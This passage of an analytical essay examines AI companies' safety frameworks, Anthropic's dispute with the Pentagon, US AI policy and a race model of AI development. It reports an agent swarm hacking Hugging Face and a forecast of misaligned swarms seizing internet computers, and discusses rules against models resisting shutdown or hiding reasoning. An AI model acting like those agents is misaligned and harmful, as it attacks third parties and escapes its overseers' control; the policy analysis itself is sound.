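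Shared staff could also explain the resemblance between the earliest frameworks. Amodei founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI employees, and by Dubach's count roughly fourteen OpenAI researchers followed him out. Some of the thinking behind both companies' policies may date from when their staff worked together at OpenAI, in which case neither company copied the other. This explanation works less well for Google DeepMind and hardly at all for Naver, a South Korean internet company.

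OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have taken the idea directly from METR, its source. Even if they did, Anthropic may still have mattered by showing that a company could adopt a framework and stay in business, which METR couldn't show because it had no frontier model of its own.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare the wording of the frameworks. If rivals had copied Anthropic closely, their policies should share its unusual features. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. OpenAI and Microsoft grade dangerous abilities with words such as "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", which looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's term and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Microsoft's vocabulary is closest to that of OpenAI,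 its longtime partner, and rivals don't seem to have adopted Anthropic's most distinctive term.

This is weak evidence, because a company that borrows an idea can easily rename it. Dated drafts would be better evidence, as would testimony from the people who wrote the frameworks about which documents they worked from and who asked them to start. Without those, the most likely account is that METR and Anthropic together did a lot to bring about the first few frameworks, and the Seoul commitments led to most of the rest.

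### How alike the frameworks are

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for releasing a model, some form of oversight and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven include security for model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Fewer include the elements that could cost a company most. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven describe how the company will make sure its tests bring out everything a model can do. Six companies include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

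The frameworks also cover different dangers. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's leaves out the last of these. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, so it shares a name with Anthropic's framework but addresses largely different problems.

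Even companies that worry about the same danger may set different thresholds for it, so a model could plausibly cross one company's threshold and not another's. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Microsoft's "high" level similarly includes meaningful help to someone with a scientific education in developing and delivering a known threat. OpenAI's "high" level also concerns people with basic training, but OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

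*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that because thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, a company can justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet commitments similar to those of its competitors. The paper also gives companies a reason to want real imitation, since one company's safeguards protect the public less if others don't adopt comparable ones. For example, a person whom Claude refuses to help with a weapon can try another model.

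Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the quality of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

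| Area | Score from adopting every best practice | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

If the race to the top were working well, the median score should be moving towards the combined best of 54%. One set of scores can't show movement, but it does show how much was left to copy two years after the first framework. The gap is widest in governance, where copying ought to be easiest because it takes no new science. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and the median company scored zero. Anthropic's overall score of 34% was also 20 points below the combined best, so its rivals had stronger commitments on some criteria.

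These scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, and are weak evidence of how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

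Imitation can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to what competitors have already released, so a careless release by one company allows the others to relax their standards. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Anthropic has since dropped one of its central pledges.

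Dubach proposed comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged that the evidence up to May 2026 favoured capabilities. Comparing China with the United States supports this. Chinese models have followed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, but Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments, still had no published framework more than two years after Anthropic's. The contrast is less clear within the United States, where OpenAI took only three months to follow Anthropic. Dubach's comparison would show whether imitation is keeping up with the danger, but a company could have real influence over its rivals' practices even if it is not.

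### A promise that a rival matched within the month

A practice that no law required would be a cleaner test. Amodei committed Anthropic to one on 12 September 2026, when he promised independent third-party evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how leaders of other AI companies responded. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work.

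This looks like a fast race to the top, but the companies were also reacting to the same events. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a few days before Amodei's essay, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that Altman had hinted at a forthcoming collaboration between AI companies the day before the essay appeared. Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman told Herrera that companies had floated the idea of such evaluators for years. He said several obstacles had delayed it, including the difficulty of finding a neutral third party and deciding how the arrangement would work in practice.

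Anthropic thus seems to have been the first to commit firmly and publicly to an idea already in circulation, much as it had been with METR's idea in 2023. Amodei wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. If OpenAI gives its evaluators equally deep access, that will be better evidence of imitation than its promise was.

The two episodes allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's influence before and after it reached the top of the rankings. OpenAI took three months to publish something similar when Anthropic was a runner-up in 2023, and less than one month when Anthropic was among the leaders in 2026. That fits Amodei's view that a leader has more influence on other companies. However, it takes longer to write a framework than to make a promise, and in 2026 the whole industry was under pressure from a crisis.

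### Racing to the top from second place

If a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without leading, it has less reason to seek the lead. Amodei acknowledged a drawback of leading, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but well enough, and says the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

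Mowshowitz drew a less comfortable conclusion from the same admission. He argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while also encouraging them to race to the top on safety. A company can compete on safety while it is second or tied for first in capability. Being first therefore gains Anthropic only additional influence over its rivals, which it has to weigh against the additional acceleration towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate". Someone who believes that Anthropic's practices come close to what safety requires would value the additional influence more highly.

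Anthropic published the first of the frameworks while it was behind OpenAI, which supports Mowshowitz on the factual point. It doesn't show that a company in tenth place could have the same influence. In Stelling and colleagues' figures, most of the industry has ignored some good practices at companies other than Anthropic.

A lead might even discourage imitation. Dubach argued that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. Amodei's story about hiring suggests the opposite, since a company that loses more candidates to Anthropic has more reason to ask what attracts them. Both effects could occur, but for different practices, because only some practices help a company recruit.

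### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's own models, is a test of whether a company can propose norms without a technical lead. Its models are not among the strongest. On the page for its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, the company advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as having "competitive reasoning" at a mid-weight price, rather than as a leading model.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models and asked the public to comment over six weeks. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the code was 37 pages long and would guide the development of models from 2027. Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four constraints: models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand the scope of their work without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide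 their reasoning from human auditors. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts and said Microsoft would use it to train its models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He also wanted the public's views on unsettled questions, such as how AI should treat someone in a sensitive state.

The code did well at the agenda-setting stage. News outlets covered it the day it appeared, and within weeks Rosenbacke and colleagues cited its shutdown rule as the right one for a machine, though they objected that it didn't specify who controls the switch. But Microsoft is one of the world's largest companies, and a small developer with equally good models could not have counted on that much attention. The case shows that a company can get attention without a technical lead, but not that it could do so without size or money.

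Microsoft also borrowed much of its draft code. Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude years earlier, and its rules already prohibited models from ever resisting shutdown. Microsoft's draft sets out a chain of command for its models, as OpenAI's published rules do. Amodei's September essay came out two days before the code but probably didn't prompt it, since BNN Bloomberg reported that the draft had taken five to six months. Microsoft, which is behind the leaders, seems to have imitated them more slowly, adopting the form of their documents and some of the content.

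Microsoft broke with Anthropic on the moral status of AI. Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could be sentient or have moral status. Microsoft's draft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or be entitled to rights. Microsoft can't have copied this position from Anthropic, and no safety law requires it. So if OpenAI or Google wrote a similar denial into the rules for their own models and credited Microsoft's draft, that would be fairly clear evidence of a company without a technical lead setting a norm for those ahead of it.

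## Do governments listen to the leading AI companies?

A rival can copy or ignore a frontier company's practices, but a government can also buy the company's models, ban them, or turn its proposals into law. In 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use Claude without limits. That same year, frontier companies asked for closer oversight, and Anthropic also asked for slower AI progress. The American government responded with mostly voluntary measures, none of which limits the speed of progress.

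### The Pentagon's demand

By early 2026 the American military was using Claude for classified work. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

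On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The administration went well beyond cancelling a contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that it also ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company.

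Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave most of the official reasons in a memo. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. CDR Salamander (2026), whose blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* presents Michael's side, noted that first-hand accounts from either party are rare.

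### What rivals accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and Altman said the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the wording OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. In March, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

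The two companies therefore described similar limits but gave different people the power to change them. Anthropic's limits would have held even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI's limit on weapons depended largely on laws and policies that the government can rewrite. Anthropic's refusal may still have helped OpenAI get the surveillance clause, since the publicity gave both OpenAI and the Pentagon a reason to show that they had limits too. If so, Anthropic had a little influence over the norms in OpenAI's contract.

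### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the first law and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. But her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI explained that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but a government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for them.

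On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. Under that act, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition required no bad motive. Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

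Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, which defines the risk more narrowly. The two courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for regulation. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public advocacy reduced its influence with the administration, as Leicht had warned it might. On the majority's account, the Pentagon would have treated a company that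 refused the same term the same way, even if it had never commented on policy.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The label under the 2018 act stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

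### Did the government's need for Claude give Anthropic leverage?

In February, switching to another supplier looked expensive for the Pentagon because Claude was, according to press accounts at the time, the only frontier model on its classified systems. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September.

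The 180 days ran out on 2 September. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that the military withdrew Claude more than a month late and that nobody had explained the delay. Replacing Claude therefore took at least seven months, and the Pentagon preferred this to accepting two restrictions. Anthropic gained some time because the military wanted its model, but it didn't get the terms changed.

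The military's dependence on Claude also worked against Anthropic. As the Pentagon relied more on Claude, Anthropic could do more damage by withdrawing it, which strengthened Michael's case for removing it. A supplier's technical lead also gives a customer that fears being cut off a reason to find a second supplier.

Other parts of the government were keener to have Anthropic's models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, described agencies clamouring in June for new AI tools without any guidance from the White House. In September the Pentagon had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, wrote that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. Mythos had no close substitute in the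 spring, so it makes sense that demand for it survived a political quarrel. But an agency that wants a model to defend its networks doesn't need autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so it loses nothing by accepting Anthropic's limits.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative. Both companies were at the frontier in February, yet the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and signed a contract with OpenAI on the same weekend. Distance from the frontier can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's formula and Anthropic didn't, though their relations with the administration may also have mattered.

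The refusal probably did more for Anthropic's credibility than for its bargaining position. The contract was small, worth up to $200 million to a company with annualised revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The threat to its business with military contractors was much larger. A company that wanted only to look principled would have had good reason to give in at that point, so the refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's principles were sincere. Anthropic also benefited, as Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days.

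### How Mythos changed the agenda

The other case concerns AI regulation, which Anthropic had wanted for years. Amodei testified in favour of it before a Senate committee in July 2023, but Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. In early May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call".

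Trump signed an order on the review of frontier models on 2 June, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). This is the best evidence in either case that a technical lead can influence a government, because only a company with a model unusually good at hacking could have caused that shock. But Anthropic had already been arguing for regulation for about three years. The new element was a demonstration of hacking ability, which AISI's tests had partly confirmed. A rival that reached the same ability first could have caused the same alarm without asking for any rule.

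Eight days later, Amodei asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

Anthropic's CEO wanted the government to require testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

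In June, three other company heads called for an international coalition led by the United States, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the industry.

The companies also had early access to the government's plans. On 4 August the White House went over its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but it would not release the text to the public, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could hardly influence the framework. Microsoft was included even though it had no leading model of its own, so the invitation can't have depended on a technical lead.

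### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for pacing the frontier, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

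Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, so extra time would have taught them little. He thought current models were different, and that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

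Altman made the same promise about evaluators. Musk agreed and Hassabis gave a more qualified endorsement, but neither committed his company to anything specific. The government was less receptive. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two days after the essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

### The White House Accord

Trump nevertheless signed an agreement with six companies on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to set up and monitor internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that a committee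 of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The Accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps more than the other two. Amodei wrote that it "advocated similar steps across the industry". But an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day, and the difference will depend on what access each company grants. The companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues noted, so the Accord did not change their behaviour on those measures.

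Trump went the other way on speed, promising on the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

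Amodei's essay may have helped bring about the Accord, but there were other causes. The meeting took place five weeks before the midterm elections, and the White House wanted to calm Americans' fears about AI. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and local opposition to data centres all added to the pressure.

The United States and China had also agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement fits Amodei's third step, but his essay, published less than two weeks earlier, is unlikely to have caused it, because governments usually prepare such agreements well before a state visit. Trump did not want much more cooperation with China. He saw America's technical lead as a reason to avoid international rules rather than a way to shape them, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

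### The principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei published Part 2 of his essay, with five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside frontier companies.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would take over the work of improving AI.
5. The law paces the frontier more broadly.

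Amodei also took positions that an industry lobbyist would normally avoid. He wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quoted, that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He supported three bills on AI chips as part of his answer to the worry that China would catch up.

The proposals came at a better time than the September essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and some of their leaders want an AI law. Trump could still resist a bill. If Congress does adopt some of the principles, the election will have contributed more than any change in Anthropic's technical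 position.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Result by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Binding, against Anthropic |
| Mandatory government testing of dangerous models | An order on reviewing frontier models, without the mandatory tests Amodei wanted | Voluntary for developers |
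| A coalition of countries led by the United States | Nothing in the Accord | None |
| A standards body for the industry | A planned committee of about ten people to watch over the Accord | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Promises from Anthropic and OpenAI, and external auditors under the Accord | Voluntary |
| Shared limits on the rate of progress | Nothing in the Accord | None |
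| Coordination with China | A channel for AI incidents | Agreement between governments |
| Federal law on the five principles | Proposal only | None |

The only binding federal act in the table went against the company that had made a request. The states have been more responsive. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Voluntary restraint has also had some effect. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. Altman said the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", but nobody can hold OpenAI to that if it changes its mind.

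Federal officials were most willing to adopt measures the companies were already taking, such as internal controls, and least willing to adopt measures that would slow the companies down. This looks more like an administration choosing the parts of the companies' proposals that suited its own aim of rapid growth than like the leading company dictating policy.

### The capture objection

Some critics think Anthropic's requests to governments serve its own interests. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that it was driving state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers is a reasonable answer to that complaint, although companies can outgrow an exemption and then face rules their older rivals helped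 write.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised a different problem. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might well want all companies to stop where they are.

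The usual reply is that a slowdown would hurt the companies that ask for it. This is clearly true if a company slows down alone, since its rivals would overtake it, but less clear if all companies slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes the proposal more practical but also weaker evidence of sincerity.

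Whether pacing would protect the leader depends on how the limit works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 6 points ahead on some index and that both it and its rival gain 2 points a month. The rival is then three months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed to 1 point a month, the rival is six months behind and the leader has twice as long to profit from each advance, so Sacks and Karpf would have good grounds for suspicion. If the rule instead slows only the company at the front to 1 point a month, the rival gains a point on it every month and catches up after six months.

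Amodei's positions on state law and lawsuits are better evidence against regulatory capture. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and limited its liability. But so far these are positions on a bill that doesn't exist. They will be stronger evidence if Anthropic keeps to them when Congress offers it a weaker bill that includes legal protection.

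Capture can also mean too little regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. By that standard the Accord is more suspicious than Amodei's proposals, because it lets six companies appear to accept oversight without any legal penalty for ignoring it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar criticism, telling Rugaber and colleagues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the harm.

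### Lobbying, money and economic weight

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Of the 17 experts, 15 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 capturing academic research, and 9 managing information. Seven mentioned the status of industry figures, and seven the media. A technical lead could help with several of these, especially managing information and gaining status. But a rich company with mediocre models can also gain influence by paying for lobbyists, research grants and publicity.

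AI companies' spending on lobbying has not matched the strength of their models. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the federal government, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic, although both had stronger models than Meta for much of the year. Those sums have since grown, and campaign contributions are now even larger. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

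Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. No public evidence shows that the donation affected the Pentagon's choice of OpenAI over Anthropic two months into 2026, and Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why it lost its contract. But donations can buy access and goodwill, and a higher benchmark score is a poor substitute for either when an administration already dislikes a company's politics.

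At the White House lunch on the day of the Accord, Trump put Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right and Musk on his left, though Nvidia is mainly a chip maker and xAI's models were not among the top three. Both men's companies matter to the investment boom, which has raised growth and share prices, and Trump praised the executives at length for the growth he expected from AI. The companies also offered more money for schools near their data centres and steps to lower energy costs. An administration that relies on this spending has reason to listen to the companies behind it and ignore the one that asks everybody to slow down.

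## Does staying ahead weaken the restraint it is meant to buy?

A company that asks everybody to slow down could also slow down alone. Anthropic has mostly declined to, arguing that it would lose its place at the frontier and its influence over how others build AI. Critics think this reasoning defeats itself. If several developers care about safety and each believes it must be at the front to have influence, each will build faster to get there. Their rivals respond, so nobody gains much ground, but all of them reach dangerous systems sooner. Building faster also takes a great deal of money, most of it from investors and customers who want better models soon. By the time a cautious developer reaches the front, it may depend too much on that money to exercise the restraint it had planned.

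The claims about speed and money are independent. A developer funded entirely by charitable gifts would still push its rivals to hurry, and one that put no pressure on its rivals could still become dependent on its investors.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

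Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, and its only rival has a capability of 0.7 and puts nothing into safety. The rival scores 0.7, so the leader can put just under 0.1 into safety and still win, which leaves about a 90% chance of disaster. If the rival's capability were 0.3, the leader could put almost 0.5 into safety and reduce that chance to about 50%. If the two were level, the leader couldn't put anything into safety without losing.

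Real rivals may be less reckless, since a disaster hurts them too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore let every team choose its safety level, s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s, a rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e.

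When enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and a lead of 0.1 again allows a safety level of only 0.1. When enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows total safety.

A large lead can therefore give a company room for restraint, but the companies now at the front trade places every few weeks, so they have very little. The closest real example of such restraint is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview while the model was well ahead of its rivals at hacking. Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to countries, hoping that democracies can gain a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

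### More teams and more knowledge

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know about each other. The chances of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
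| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. They also make each team less likely to win, and a team's recklessness does it no harm if it loses. Knowledge is dangerous because a team that finds a rival close behind can't take many precautions without falling behind, whereas a team that knows nothing has to plan for an average race. Lower enmity always helps. With two teams that know everything, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

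The pattern has exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win. If enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

Taken literally, this means public rankings of AI models do some harm. But not knowing rivals' capabilities may be worse in practice than in the race model. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing. Teams in the model know how capabilities are distributed, even if they don't know who has which, but a real company that doesn't know how capable its rivals are may assume the worst.

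The race model leaves out much else. It has a single finish line, while real companies release one AI model after another and can change course between releases. It assumes that every precaution slows a company down, though some customers pay more for an AI model that behaves reliably. It includes no laws and no employees who might resign. Some omission of this kind must matter, because companies that are nearly level in the race model spend almost nothing on safety, and real ones spend more.

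The model assigns teams their capabilities by chance, so no team can invest more to get ahead. This is its most important omission for the self-defeat argument. The model shows what a lead is worth to a team that already has one, but not whether pursuing one is wise. If every team tried equally hard to get ahead, the gaps between them would stay the same and the race would end earlier.

### How Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy

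Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a safety promise that did not depend on the company's position in the AI race. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was still "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

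Anthropic had already loosened some details of its safety policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question didn't warrant that protection.

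Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

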